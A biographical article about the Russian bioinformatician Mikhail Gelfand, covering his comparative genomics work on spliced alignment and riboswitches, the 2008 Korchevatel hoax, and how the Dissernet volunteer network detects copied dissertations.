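# Mikhail Gelfand: bioinformatician, co-founder of Dissernet and editor at Troitsky Variant

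## Training, posts and teaching

Mikhail Sergeyevich Gelfand (born 25 October 1963 in Moscow) is a Russian bioinformatician. Bioinformatics uses mathematics and computing to interpret biological data, mainly DNA and protein sequences. Gelfand trained as a mathematician and works largely in comparative genomics, which compares the genomes of different species and infers what genes and control signals do from what stays the same, disappears or moves. Outside biology, he is known for co-founding Dissernet, a volunteer network formed in January 2013 that checks Russian dissertations for copying and publishes the results. He also helps to edit *Troitsky Variant – Nauka* (*Troitsky Variant*), a newspaper produced by scientists and science journalists.

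### DNA, genes and genomes

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for something the cell makes, usually a protein. The genome is all of an organism's DNA. In *Биоинформатика. Молекулярная биология между пробиркой и компьютером*, a set of slides for a school mathematics circle at Moscow State University, Gelfand (2015) wrote that a bacterial genome has several million nucleotides and between 600 and 9,000 genes, and that about 90% of its DNA codes for proteins. The human genome has around three billion nucleotides. A few thousand letters are about 0.1% of the genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* and about 0.0001% of the human one.

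Machines now read DNA quickly and cheaply, but working out what it does takes much longer. Gelfand told the school pupils that intercepting a coded message is different from understanding it. He had made the same point in a report to the Russian Academy of Sciences, *Научное сообщение доктора биологических наук Гельфанда Михаила Сергеевича*, where he counted 373,000 Google results for the phrase "human genome deciphered". GenBank, the main public store of DNA sequences, was then doubling about every eighteen months. In 2007 it held almost 200 billion nucleotides, including more than 600 complete genomes, and nobody had tested in a laboratory what most of that DNA did.

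### From mathematics to biology

Gelfand graduated from Moscow State University in 1985 with a degree in mathematics. According to Skoltech (the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, a graduate university near Moscow where he is a professor), he specialised in functional analysis, the branch of mathematics that treats functions as points in a space. Kirillov (2023), in *Israel M. Gelfand*, ranks his grandfather Israel among the most influential mathematicians of the twentieth century. Gerovitch's *Creative Discomfort* recounts that Israel had already worked on biology at the same university, where he ran a biology seminar and set up a laboratory for mathematical methods in biology.

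Gelfand explained his move into bioinformatics at a public talk in Moscow in May 2015, which Vechnaya Molodost's *Lecture on molecular evolution* (2015) reproduces. He said he had realised that he could not do mathematics well enough to justify his surname. He half-jokingly called bioinformatics in the 1980s a science for losers and said that many of the people who came to it had failed as biologists or as mathematicians, counting himself among the failed mathematicians. He made an exception for Alexey Kondrashov, an evolutionary biologist who was already good at his subject and added computing to it.

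Bioinformatics attracted Gelfand because a newcomer had little to learn before starting. So few people published in the field that he could read all or nearly all the new work by going to the library once a week. He would then think of a problem and read only the biology it required. He never learned laboratory work, which he did not need.

Gelfand told this story three decades later to amuse an audience, so his self-mockery should not be taken too literally. The practical part is easier to believe, because a field with little literature and no laboratory to equip was easy to enter for anyone who could do statistics and get time on a computer. Gelfand also thought that people moved from physics and mathematics into other sciences but not in the other direction. He knew many people who, like him, held a first research degree in physics and mathematics and a second in another science, and could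 think of nobody who had done the reverse. He admitted that he had always meant to collect the figures but never had.

The low cost of entry to bioinformatics was still an advantage in 2015. In an interview that year, *About bioinformatics and molecular evolution* (Novak, 2015), Gelfand said that a bioinformatician in Russia could work normally as long as the internet stayed on, because the data were mostly open, and that he had European co-authors whom he knew only by e-mail. Experimental biologists had a much harder time. They paid several times the foreign price for materials, and an antibody that should stay in liquid nitrogen could spend two weeks at customs in an ordinary refrigerator or a drawer. Russian law also stopped them from sending biological samples abroad.

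### The two theses

Gelfand defended his first thesis, "Prediction of splicing sites and protein-coding regions in DNA of higher eukaryotes", in 1993. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells keep their DNA in a nucleus, and the "higher" ones include animals and plants. In their genes, parts that code for protein (exons) usually alternate with parts that do not (introns). The cell copies the whole gene into RNA, a related molecule, then cuts out the introns and joins the exons, which is called splicing. To work out which protein a stretch of DNA encodes, researchers must first find where these cuts fall.

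The signals that mark the cuts are weak. Nearly every intron begins with the letters GT and ends with AG, but if the four letters were equally common, any given pair would occur by chance about once in every sixteen positions. A program that relied on those pairs alone would report far more false sites than real ones. Programs therefore also have to examine the letters around each candidate site and check whether the stretch between two sites has the letter statistics typical of protein-coding DNA. Gelfand had been publishing on the statistics of mammalian splicing sites since 1989, so the thesis drew together several years of work.

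Sources differ on where Gelfand earned his 1993 degree. Some list Moscow State University, but his curriculum vitae on Academia Europaea's *Mikhail Gelfand* page and his Skoltech staff record both list the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Biophysics in Pushchino, a town of research institutes south of Moscow. The institute is the better supported answer, though both versions may be correct, since a Russian researcher can write a thesis at one institution and defend it at another.

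His second thesis, "Computer analysis and prediction of functional features in DNA sequences", followed in 1998 at GosNIIGenetika, a Moscow institute for the genetics of industrial microorganisms. Its title is broader than that of his first thesis, since a functional feature is any stretch of DNA that does a job in the cell, including genes and the signals that switch them on and off. The degree was in biology, whereas his first thesis had earned him one in physics and mathematics. He became a full professor of bioinformatics in 2007.

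By 2015 Gelfand tended to play down the word "bioinformatics". In the Moscow talk he compared it to microscopy, a set of techniques that supports other people's experiments and puts the person using them in the middle of a list of fifty authors. He said the science he did for himself was molecular evolution, the study of how DNA and protein sequences change over time. That describes his later interests better than his two theses, which were both about prediction methods.

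### Degrees, VAK and the Academy

Russia has two research degrees. The Candidate of Sciences is roughly a PhD. According to HSE University's *Mikhail S. Gelfand*, it is at the same international level, and its holder can rise to associate professor. The Doctor of Sciences is a higher doctorate, which researchers usually earn some years later with a second thesis. "Professor", as awarded to Gelfand in 2007, is an academic title that requires no further thesis.

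To earn either degree, a researcher defends a thesis before a dissertation council, a panel of perhaps two dozen specialists at a university or research institute. The council votes, and traditionally it then sent its decision to the Higher Attestation Commission (VAK), the state body that oversees research degrees. VAK's expert panels could overturn the vote. Gelfand earned both his degrees when this was the only route. VAK also keeps the list of journals whose articles count towards a degree.

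A government decree of 11 May 2017 opened the way for several dozen universities and institutes to award degrees on their own authority, which only the state universities of Moscow and St Petersburg could do before. Troitsky Variant (2017) printed opposite views of the change. The sociologist Grigory Yudin welcomed it. He argued that if the state did not trust two dozen doctors of science to judge one candidate, none of them would feel responsible for the verdict, and that councils rarely rejected anyone, since a refusal could bring them trouble. He thought a university that awarded degrees in its own name would have a reputation to lose.

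Andrei Tsaturyan, a specialist in biomechanics who had served on a VAK expert panel, expected the reverse. He thought that councils that had produced fake dissertations had stopped because VAK could close them, and that they would resume once it could not. The two men disagreed partly because they worked in different fields. Tsaturyan conceded that VAK's social science panels included very few internationally known scholars, but in mathematics and mechanics he had seen VAK hold theses to a fairly high standard. Yudin's remedy suits fields where the central reviewers are weak, but it removes a useful check elsewhere.

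Gelfand has spent much of his career at institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences, a state-funded body of elected members. The Academy ran several hundred research institutes until 2013, when a reform transferred them to a federal agency. In 2018 they passed to the Ministry of Science and Higher Education. The institutes still carry the Academy's name and the Academy still advises on their research, but the ministry, which also oversees VAK, controls their funding and makes the final decision on who directs them.

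### Posts

According to Skoltech's profile, Gelfand held research positions at the Institute of Protein Research and GosNIIGenetika early in his career, then became director of science at the Moscow arm of Integrated Genomics. The profile gives no dates for these posts, but all three ended long ago.

His longest documented affiliation is with the Kharkevich Institute for Information Transmission Problems (IITP) of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. By January 2013, when Vechnaya Molodost's *Bioinformatics is useful and "useless"* (2013) reported on one of his lectures, he was its deputy director and headed its Research and Training Center of Bioinformatics. BiATA's *Mikhail S. Gelfand*, from the speaker list for a 2017 conference, still described him as in charge of science there. By March 2022 Skoltech (2022) described him only as the head of a laboratory at IITP, which suggests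 that he had given up the deputy directorship by then. There was later a public dispute over the institute's leadership. Math-Net.Ru's *Gel'fand Mikhail Sergeevich*, an entry in a Russian database of mathematicians, still listed IITP as his affiliation in 2026, though such databases are often slow to record a departure.

The 2017 speaker list gives Gelfand's post as professor at Moscow State University's faculty of bioengineering and bioinformatics, but it is uncertain whether he still teaches there. He also works at the university's Belozersky Institute, its centre for physico-chemical biology. In April 2026 the institute's staff page, *Гельфанд Михаил Сергеевич*, gave his rank as leading researcher and listed papers up to 2025.

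According to HSE University, a large state university in Moscow, Gelfand started there in 2016. An older version of his HSE profile listed him as an affiliated researcher in a department of complex system modelling. In April 2026 he was a visiting lecturer in the computer science faculty and the scientific supervisor of a degree programme.

Skoltech appears to be his main employer. He was a professor at its centre for data-intensive biomedicine by 2017, and the Russian state broadcaster RT still introduced him as a Skoltech professor in a September 2026 item about ancient DNA, *Биоинформатик Гельфанд рассказал, как учёные отсеивают постороннюю ДНК*. The university's staff record also lists him as vice-president for biomedical research, but the record is undated and RT mentioned only the professorship, so it is less certain that he held that post in 2026.

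He has also done a good deal of editing. In 1993 he and Pavel Pevzner, later a leading designer of algorithms for biology, edited a special issue of the journal *BioSystems* on "computer genetics". He became an associate editor of the *Journal of Computational Biology* in 1997 and joined the board of *PLoS Biology* in 2003.

Gelfand has won two Baev Prizes, Russian awards for genomics, according to Academia Europaea's page *Mikhail S. Gelfand*. The state council for the human genome programme gave him the first in 1999, and the Academy of Sciences gave him the second in 2007 for computer comparative genomics. Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars, elected him to its informatics section in 2010. The International Society for Computational Biology made him a Fellow in 2022.

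### Teaching

When Gelfand entered bioinformatics, he could teach himself from a weekly trip to the library, whereas his students have courses. The plan for 2025 entrants to Moscow State University's faculty of bioengineering and bioinformatics (Спирин, 2025, *Чем будем заниматься?*) starts with a semester of practical computing. Students then spend a semester on protein sequences and structures and another on DNA and RNA, with the statistical language R alongside. In the fourth semester they study evolution and protein families, learn Python and defend coursework. This is the present staff's syllabus, and it is unclear how much of it goes back to Gelfand, but the faculty has been important to his research. In 2015 he said that many members of his laboratory came from there. Others came from the university's mathematics faculty, experimental biology departments and an institute of chemical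 technology.

Gelfand's responsibility is clearer in the programmes he has led. He led the training centre at IITP, which offered teaching within a research institute. He is still the scientific supervisor of HSE's programme in Data Analysis in Biology and Medicine, responsible for its academic content.

At Skoltech he has taught a course in comparative genomics. It starts with homology, the similarity between genes that descend from a common ancestor, and how reliably that similarity indicates function. It then covers horizontal transfer (the movement of genes between organisms other than from parent to offspring), genome rearrangement, the combined DNA of microbial communities, and functional annotation (predicting what a gene does when nobody has studied it experimentally).

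## Finding what genes do by comparing genomes

Natural selection tends to preserve useful DNA, while mutations build up in the rest. If two species still share a sequence long after their lineages split, it probably has a function. Gelfand has applied this reasoning to two main problems. In animals and plants, where introns break up the genes, he used it to work out which pieces of DNA belong to a gene. Bacterial genes are mostly unbroken and much easier to find, so in bacteria he used it to work out which genes a cell switches on and off together. These groupings are often the best clue to what an unstudied gene does.

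### Spliced alignment

In 1996 Gelfand, Pavel Pevzner and Andrey Mironov, a bioinformatician who became one of Gelfand's most frequent co-authors, published a way of finding human genes. The paper appeared in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Earlier programs, including those in Gelfand's first thesis, relied on splicing signals and the letter statistics of coding DNA. *Las Vegas Algorithms for Gene Recognition* (Sze and Pevzner, 1997) put the correlation between predicted and real genes at about 70% for such programs. Even the best of them got fewer than half of the exons right. Lowering the threshold for accepting an exon let in many false ones, while raising it lost true ones.

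The 1996 method relies on a known protein. Most human proteins have relatives in other animals, and the databases held many of these. If the mouse version of a protein is on record, the right exons in the human DNA should be the ones that, once joined, encode a very similar protein.

The program first lists candidate exons. An exon in the middle of a gene lies between the AG that ends one intron and the GT that begins the next. The first exon starts with ATG, the signal to begin a protein, and the last one ends with a stop signal. The list contains many false exons, but the program only needs it to include the true ones.

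The program then looks for the best chain, a set of candidate exons that follow one another along the DNA without overlapping. It joins the exons in a chain and aligns the result with the known protein, which Sze and Pevzner call the target. Aligning two sequences means writing them in parallel and inserting gaps where needed. Matching letters raise the alignment's score, and mismatches and gaps usually lower it.

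A hundred candidates can form up to 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one. Dynamic programming avoids this by solving small versions of the problem, storing the answers and building the larger ones from them. Let gᵢ be the letter at position i of the DNA, tⱼ the letter at position j of the target, and A(x, y) the score for pairing two letters, with "–" for a gap. S(i, j, B) is the best score for aligning the first j letters of the target with a chain that has reached position i, inside candidate exon B. It is the largest of three numbers:

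- S(i−1, j−1, B) + A(gᵢ, tⱼ), which pairs the two current letters
- S(i−1, j, B) + A(gᵢ, –), which pairs the DNA letter with a gap
- S(i, j−1, B) + A(–, tⱼ), which pairs the target letter with a gap

At the first letter of B there is no earlier position inside the exon, so the program has to link B to whatever came before. It replaces S(i−1, j−1, B) with P(i, j−1) and S(i−1, j, B) with P(i, j), where P(i, j) is the best score of any complete chain that ends before position i. P has a simple rule of its own:

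P(i, j) = the larger of P(i−1, j) and the best S(i−1, j, B) among exons B that end at i−1

P(1, j) is the score for pairing the first j target letters with gaps, since no exon has appeared yet. For DNA of n letters and a target of m letters, the final score is P(n+1, m). The program traces back through the stored scores to find which exons produced it.

As a toy example, suppose the DNA is ACGTAGCCTGCA and the target, written in DNA letters for simplicity, is ACGTTGCA. The candidate exons are ACGT (positions 1 to 4), GTAG (3 to 6) and TGCA (9 to 12). Each match adds one point, and each mismatch or gap subtracts one. The first two exons overlap, so no chain can contain both.

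| Exons in the chain | Joined sequence | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| First | ACGT | 0 |
| Second | GTAG | −2 |
| Third | TGCA | 0 |
| First and third | ACGTTGCA | 8 |
| Second and third | GTAGTGCA | 2 |

When the program reaches the third exon at position 9, it has already computed the best score for covering the first four letters of the target. The first exon scores 4 there and the second scores −2, so P(9, 4) is 4. The third exon adds four matches, bringing the total to 8. Reusing this result saves almost no work when there are three candidates, but this kind of reuse makes the search possible when there are hundreds. Sze and Pevzner reported that typical cases took a few minutes on a workstation of the time.

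A real search compares proteins. Three DNA letters, called a codon, specify one unit of protein. An intron can split a codon, so the program also has to keep track of leftover letters from one exon to the next.

### Accuracy and limits

With a related mammalian protein as the target, the average correlation between predicted and actual human genes was 99%. Pevzner was still dissatisfied. He and Sze pointed out that biologists could not tell which predictions contained errors, so they still had to check them all in the laboratory. Pevzner and Sze's version of the algorithm made no prediction when the result was uncertain. It gave entirely correct predictions for 37% of human genes with a known mammalian relative.

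Very short candidate exons caused another problem. When the target was only a distant relative, the program could piece together a false gene from many of them. Sze and Pevzner compared this to building a sentence from random scraps of text, which is far easier with a thousand two-letter scraps than with a thousand five-letter ones. They reduced the problem by filtering candidates strictly, keeping only 3% of the short middle exons and 15% of the long ones.

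The method does not work when no related protein is known, which is the case for the genes that are newest to science. Annotation programs now usually combine alignments to known proteins and RNA with statistical models, and some newer ones use neural networks trained on many genomes. Spliced alignment is still used. *SplicedFamAlign* (2019), which extended it to families of related genes, calls it an effective method for gene recognition.

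### How often human genes have several versions

A cell can splice the same gene in more than one way, for instance by skipping an exon, and so make different proteins from it. Biologists knew many examples of this alternative splicing in the 1990s but had no good figure for how common it was. In *Frequent Alternative Splicing of Human Genes* (1999), Mironov, James Fickett and Gelfand used spliced alignment to estimate this. Instead of a protein, their program used RNA fragments that other laboratories had sequenced from many human tissues. Fully spliced RNA contains only exons, so aligning it with the DNA shows where it was spliced.

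They examined 392 human genes and found alternative splicing in 35%. Of the alternatively spliced genes, 80% varied in the stretch before the coding region and 20% within it. They took this as a sign that cells use splicing to control genes as well as to vary proteins.

The main danger was that some variants were mistakes by the cell or contamination with unspliced material, so the team joined fragments only if they agreed on the cuts at both ends of an intron. Only four cases looked like an intron that the cell had failed to remove. The lengths of the variable pieces also suggested that the variants were not just random errors. Adding or removing a number of letters that is not a multiple of three garbles the rest of the protein. Of 161 alternatives wholly inside coding regions, 59% changed the length by a whole number of codons, compared with about a third expected from random errors.

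The authors thought their figure was too low, because RNA collections miss variants that occur only in certain tissues. Their method had found just one form for four of 16 genes already known to have variants. In 2008, studies that sequenced RNA on a much larger scale confirmed that the figure was too low, finding alternative splicing in more than 90% of human genes with several exons.

### Finding the switches in bacteria

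Bacteria control many genes with proteins that bind to a short site just in front of a gene and block or encourage its copying into RNA. Genes with the same site usually work on the same task. If a gene of unknown function has the site that controls production of a vitamin, it is probably involved with that vitamin.

The sites are short and vary from gene to gene, so a search of one genome turns up many sequences that resemble them by chance. If a false site appears in front of any given gene with probability 0.05, a genome of 4,000 genes yields about 200 false hits, which can far outnumber the few dozen real ones. But a false site is unlikely to appear in front of the same gene in another species. The chance that one does so in four independent genomes is 0.05⁴, so the expected number among 4,000 genes is 0.025. Rodionov, Mironov and Gelfand (2002), in *Conservation of the Biotin Regulon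 and the BirA Regulatory Signal in Eubacteria and Archaea*, state the assumption that true sites mostly occur before corresponding genes, while false ones are scattered at random.

The calculation fails if the genomes are not independent. Two strains that separated recently have nearly the same DNA, so a false site in one is usually in the other too. If two of the four genomes are near copies, only three are independent, and the expected number of false hits rises twentyfold to 0.5. If all four are near copies, the number stays close to 200. Bacteria also pass genes to distant species, sometimes with the control site attached, so even a site found in two very different organisms may have a single recent source.

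Regulation also evolves. A species can lose a site, or the protein that binds it, and keep the gene. If each of the other three genomes had kept a true site with probability 0.8, a researcher who required the site in all four would miss about half of the real ones. The genomes have to be far enough apart for chance similarities to fade, but close enough for the regulation to survive. It also helps to check that each species still has that protein.

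The team did this check in its biotin study. Biotin is a vitamin that many bacteria make. In *E. coli*, a protein called BirA attaches it to the enzymes that need it. Once those enzymes have enough biotin, BirA binds to the DNA in front of the biotin genes and shuts them down. In many other species, BirA lacks the DNA-binding part. The team built a description of the binding site from species with the complete protein, then searched the genomes of species without it as a control. They found no sites in front of the biotin genes in the control group. This is good evidence that the sites are real, since chance matches would have turned up in both groups.

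They also found the site in front of *bioY*, a gene of unknown function. Some species that cannot make biotin have this gene, so it probably did not help produce biotin, and its protein had six segments suited to crossing the cell membrane. The three researchers predicted that the protein brings biotin, or something the cell turns into biotin, into the cell. In 2007, Dmitry Rodionov and German experimenters published laboratory work confirming that BioY transports biotin.

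The same logic can uncover an unknown regulator. In 2005 Gelfand and Rodionov compared 140 bacterial genomes, found a conserved signal in front of genes involved in copying DNA, and identified the protein that binds it. They did this entirely by computer, according to Innovations Report's *Bioinformatics Reveals New Gene Regulation System*.

### Riboflavin and the riboswitch

Gelfand's best-known prediction concerned riboflavin, or vitamin B2. Bacteria turn it into flavin mononucleotide (FMN), which many enzymes need, and they stop making riboflavin when they have enough FMN. Researchers assumed that a protein sensed the FMN and switched off the genes for making riboflavin. Genetic experiments in the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* produced two candidates, RibC and RibR, but both were enzymes that affected the genes indirectly, by changing the supply of FMN.

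In 1999 Gelfand was first author of a paper, written with colleagues including Mironov and the geneticist Daniel Perumov, that compared the DNA in front of riboflavin genes in a range of bacteria. They found a pattern that they could explain only as folded RNA. RNA is a single strand that folds where its letters pair up, G with C and A with U (which replaces T in RNA). A mutation in one half of a pair breaks it, and a second mutation in the other half can restore it. If one species has G and C at two positions and another has A and U, selection has probably kept the pair while the letters changed. The team named the structure the RFN element and suggested that FMN binds to it directly, with no protein involved.

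A second paper, *Regulation of riboflavin biosynthesis and transport genes in bacteria* (Vitreschak 2002), with Gelfand as last author, proposes that the binding could stop a gene by changing how the RNA folds. When FMN is bound, a short stretch of RNA downstream of the element can fold back on itself to form a hairpin. Without FMN, part of that stretch pairs with part of the element instead, and the gene stays on. The paper predicts that in most Gram-positive bacteria, one of the two broad groups that a standard stain distinguishes, the hairpin cuts off the copying of the gene, while in most Gram-negative bacteria it covers the place where the cell starts to make the protein.

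Two laboratories confirmed direct binding in 2002. Ronald Breaker's group at Yale reported it in *An mRNA structure that controls gene expression by binding FMN*, and Mironov, Gusarov and colleagues reported it in *Sensing small molecules by nascent RNA*. The first author of the second paper is Alexander Mironov, a different person from Andrey. Perumov was also an author, but Gelfand was not. Biologists now call such RNA switches riboswitches. Gelfand's group predicted one of the first riboswitches and described its structure, and others did the experiments that proved it.

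Later work has supported the proposed structure but shown that the mechanism is more complicated. Crystal structures show the element folding into six helices around FMN. Lafontaine (2024), in *The Escherichia coli ribB riboswitch senses flavin mononucleotide within a defined transcriptional window*, measured how well the *E. coli* version senses FMN while its RNA is still being copied. At an early pause in copying, about 23 nanomoles of FMN per litre was enough to switch half of the RNA. At a later pause, newly made RNA had begun to disrupt the binding site, so the amount needed rose to over 7,000 nanomoles per litre, though with a large margin of error. The switch therefore has to bind FMN within a short period, which a comparison of finished sequences could not have shown. In *E. coli*, FMN both reduces the amount of RNA and blocks protein production, so the division made in 2002 between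 these two mechanisms is less clear than it seemed.

*Biosynthesis, Regulation, and Biotechnological Production Strategies of Riboflavin (Vitamin B2)* (2026) describes the RFN element as the main control on bacterial riboflavin genes but adds that RibR, one of the two proteins originally suspected of controlling them, can override it.

### Thiamin, vitamin B12 and the age of riboswitches

Gelfand's group then studied thiamin (vitamin B1) and vitamin B12. *Riboswitches* (2004), a review by Vitreschak, Rodionov and colleagues with Gelfand as last author, describes which findings came from computers and which from the laboratory, a division that differs from the riboflavin case. For thiamin, experimenters had already found a conserved fragment and shown that a form of the vitamin acts through the RNA. Genome comparison extended the fragment to a full structure, which experiments supported. For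 B12, other researchers had shown that the vitamin binds the RNA directly and had proposed models of the RNA, and genome comparison improved those models. Crystal structures in *B12 cofactors directly stabilize an mRNA regulatory switch* (2012) later showed that two classes of B12 riboswitch share a core but differ in their outer parts.

By 2004 researchers had found at least six kinds of riboswitch, which together controlled about 2% of *B. subtilis* genes. Lafontaine puts the number of kinds at more than 55.

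Vitreschak and colleagues argued that riboswitches may be among the oldest ways of controlling genes, because they occur in very diverse organisms, work by several mechanisms and need no protein to sense the vitamin. This is plausible, but the wide distribution alone cannot settle it. They recognised that a switch that needs no protein can work in almost any species and should therefore move easily between them, so the distribution may partly reflect later transfers. They found a riboflavin operon, a group of genes that the cell copies together, that had moved with its RFN element from a Gram-positive bacterium into two relatives of *Haemophilus influenzae*. The thiamin element occurs in archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria, but only in one narrow group, which suggests that it arrived from bacteria.

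The switches can also disappear. *Reconstruction of regulatory and metabolic pathways in metal-reducing δ-proteobacteria* (2004), another of Gelfand's joint papers, covered a group of bacteria that all have the full set of riboflavin genes and thiamin elements, but most of them have no RFN element. A search that required the RFN element in every species would have rejected a real switch because of this one group.

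### Essential genes and recent work

Gelfand was also one of about twenty researchers who published a 2003 study of which genes *E. coli* needs to live. Much of the team worked at Integrated Genomics, where he was then a director in Moscow. The experimenters inserted pieces of foreign DNA at random into a large population of bacteria, let it grow in rich medium and looked for genes in which no insertions survived. They classed 620 genes as essential and 3,126 as dispensable, and found that the essential ones were more likely to have counterparts across the bacterial kingdom. The 620 probably include some genes the cell can live without, because bacteria that merely grow slowly also disappear from a mixed population. In 2006, a Japanese-led project that deleted genes one at a time found only about 300 essential genes.

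His recent papers go well beyond bacteria. In 2025 he co-authored a study of how DNA folds in *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba whose cells gather into a many-celled body when they starve. The team mapped which parts of the genome touch each other and found that it forms a row of loops. The loops tend to end between two neighbouring, very active genes that the cell reads towards each other. Computer simulations suggested that copying machinery moving along these genes hinders the proteins that pull DNA into loops.

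## Exposing fake papers and copied dissertations

### The Korchevatel hoax

In August 2008 Gelfand and colleagues at *Troitsky Variant* sent a nonsense computer science paper to a Russian journal, which published it five weeks later. The journal, whose name translates as *Journal of Scientific Publications of Postgraduate and Doctoral Students*, was on the VAK list, so articles in it counted towards a research degree. Troitsky Variant (2008) reported this on 30 September in *Четыреста первый способ Остапа Бендера*, a title that alludes to a fictional swindler with four hundred ways of getting money out of people.

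The text came from SCIgen, a program that three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written to test how carefully conferences reviewed papers. SCIgen uses a set of grammar rules to produce sentences that are grammatical but meaningless. One rule might build a sentence from a group of experts, a verb of agreement and a technical claim, and other rules then fill in each part at random.

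Gelfand's group used a paper that the students had already made public, rather than generating a new one, to see whether the reviewer would also miss outright plagiarism. They translated it into Russian with ETAP-3, a program developed at IITP, and signed it "Mikhail Zhukov". The English paper was about an invented system called Rooter, whose name became *Korchevatel*, Russian for a machine that pulls up tree stumps.

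An attentive reader could have spotted the joke. One graph gave latency in degrees Celsius, and a passage about floppy disk drives disputed the results of a 1929 study. The acknowledgements thanked Gelfand for drawing the author's attention to the problem of publishing random texts, and Jeremy Stribling, one of the students, for text generated by SCIgen.

The journal asked for payment the day after the paper arrived, before anyone had reviewed it. The review took two days. The reviewer rated the paper's novelty, methodological value and practical effectiveness as excellent and its style as unsatisfactory, and recommended publication after serious editing. The reviewer also complained in the margins that the abstract was weak and that one metaphor belonged in a newspaper. Gelfand's group sent a revised version on 15 August, and the journal accepted it the same day. The group paid 4,500 roubles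 in total.

A lawyer in Kursk had registered the journal in July 2006, and it joined the VAK list a year later. It had published 273 papers by October 2007 and 799 by September 2008. *Troitsky Variant* estimated the journal's income at between half a million and a million roubles a year. The newspaper sent the issue to every member of the editorial board it could find and offered them space to reply, since some might not have known they were on the board. VAK later removed the journal from its list.

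The hoax proved that the journal's reviewing could fail completely, but not how often it did. At the usual 5% threshold, one acceptance rules out only the possibility that the journal accepted fewer than 5% of nonsense papers. The review is better evidence than the acceptance. The reviewer read the text closely enough to correct the style and still called the science excellent, which suggests that the journal was checking only the form.

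The result is also weak evidence about other journals on the list, because Gelfand's group did not pick this one at random but noticed it because it advertised heavily on scientists' websites. It also doesn't show that the journal's other 798 papers were bad. Gelfand himself cautioned in the same issue that some of the world's most prestigious journals had published Hwang Woo-suk's fake cloning results and Jan Hendrik Schön's fake physics. However, the reviewers in those cases had been given invented but plausible data, while the reviewer in Kursk only had to notice that the sentences made no sense.

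### How Dissernet began

A degree candidate needed a thesis as well as articles in listed journals, and the thesis was just as easy to fake. Dissernet began in January 2013, when four people who had each come across copied theses started to work together. *Социальные проекты, которые изменили Россию* (Teplitsa, 2023), a book about Russian civic projects, describes how each became involved.

Andrei Zayakin, a physicist, was angry with the members of parliament who had voted in December 2012 to ban Americans from adopting Russian children. He reasoned that it was easier to prove that someone had stolen a thesis than to prove that he was a monster. Going through the deputies in alphabetical order, he took the first one with a degree, typed a phrase from the man's thesis into a search engine and eventually found 100 copied pages.

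Gelfand came to investigate dissertations through Moscow State University's boarding school for gifted young mathematicians. Its new director, Andrei Andriyanov, was a chemist with a degree in history. Former pupils found copied text in his thesis and went to Gelfand. Their joint investigation led to a dissertation council at Moscow State Pedagogical University that was producing fake theses in bulk.

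Andrei Rostovtsev, a particle physicist, wrote the software. In a November 2026 talk for the journal *Historical Expertise*, *Историки и «Диссернет»* ("Historians and Dissernet"), he recalled Zayakin saying at a rally of 100,000 people that they could check Andriyanov's whole thesis if each person took one phrase. Rostovtsev replied that a machine could do it, and wrote the program the next day. It found that the whole thesis was copied. Andriyanov invited journalists to his office to see the articles he had published, but readers noticed in the journalists' photographs that the odd and even pages were the wrong way round. According to Rostovtsev, whoever sold Andriyanov the thesis had printed a single fake copy of each article, and Andriyanov, who lost the degree, had believed they were real.

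The journalist Sergei Parkhomenko publicised the findings on his blog until Dissernet opened its own website in September 2013. The four founders agreed that nobody would be paid or be in charge, although they vote on disputed cases and legal risks.

Dissernet's founders modelled it on VroniPlag, a German site that grew out of the 2011 plagiarism case against the defence minister, Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg. German plagiarists tended to copy sentences or paragraphs and disguise the copying, whereas Russian ones copied whole pages. VroniPlag let anyone contribute, but Dissernet's founders feared sabotage, so they kept the work private and published only finished cases.

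### How an examination works

To check a thesis, volunteers first need its text. The Russian State Library keeps electronic copies of most theses, and Dissernet has downloaded them in bulk. If a thesis is missing there, someone has to scan a paper copy in a university library. Some theses have no text anywhere. In 2019 Dissernet found that the library lacked 1,052 theses from one St Petersburg university. They appeared after Zayakin complained to VAK, and it is unclear when they were written.

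The program then removes everything but the letters and cuts the text into strings of 30 or 50. It turns each string into a number, called a hash, and identical strings always give the same number. Sorting the numbers from several hundred thousand theses brings identical ones together, which is far quicker than comparing every thesis with every other. Finding copied text is also simpler than the alignments in Gelfand's own research, because copied text usually matches exactly.

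The program looks for many matches between the same two texts, because a single match is weak evidence of copying. The Russian name of the former Ministry of Education and Science of the Russian Federation has 48 letters, so any two theses that mention it share 19 different 30-letter strings. Changing one letter breaks every string that contains it but leaves the rest intact, so a plagiarist has to alter something at least every 30 letters to avoid detection.

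Next, a person reads the matching passages. Software can detect that two texts match but not which came first, so the checker compares their dates. The checker also excludes properly quoted passages. A second person then repeats the check.

The result is a table of the thesis's page numbers, with pages that contain copied text coloured by source, so a reader can see how much the author took and from where. If there is a lot of copying, Dissernet publishes the table with a note on the author. It calls a thesis in which only the title page has changed a "carbuncle", after the red gemstone.

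Volunteers may then apply to have the degree revoked. Dissertation councils sometimes ask why a physicist has signed an application about a medical thesis. Gelfand usually answers that a secondary education is enough to put two texts side by side and see whether they match.

### Who decides, and how long they have

In Dissernet's early years, an application to revoke a degree went first to the dissertation council, often the one that had awarded it, and then to VAK. Councils had little reason to condemn their own decisions. Under Dmitry Livanov, education minister until 2016, a council risked closure under a new rule if it twice cleared a copied thesis and another council or VAK then revoked the degree.

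The ministry now decides whether to revoke a degree. According to a ruling by Russia's Supreme Court (2026) on 11 February, the applicant sends the ministry copies of the suspect pages and their sources. One of VAK's expert councils gives an opinion, and VAK makes a recommendation before the ministry decides. The degree holder can challenge the ministry's order in court.

The ruling concerned a woman who had lost a medical degree in 2025. The judges rejected her argument that only a court could establish that she had copied. Officials had once considered a similar rule. The Moscow Times' *Plagiarists in High Places Might Soon Breathe Easier* reported on a draft law under which nobody could lose a degree until a court had found a breach of copyright. The law would have stopped most of Dissernet's applications, because people whose theses are copied seldom sue.

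The time limit, which used to be three years, has protected far more people. The Moscow Times reported that VAK found improper borrowing in the thesis of a Moscow university rector but could not act, because she had defended it five years earlier. Livanov dismissed her anyway. The limit is now ten years, which Dissernet calls absurd because many of the theses it has exposed are too old to act on.

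### Results

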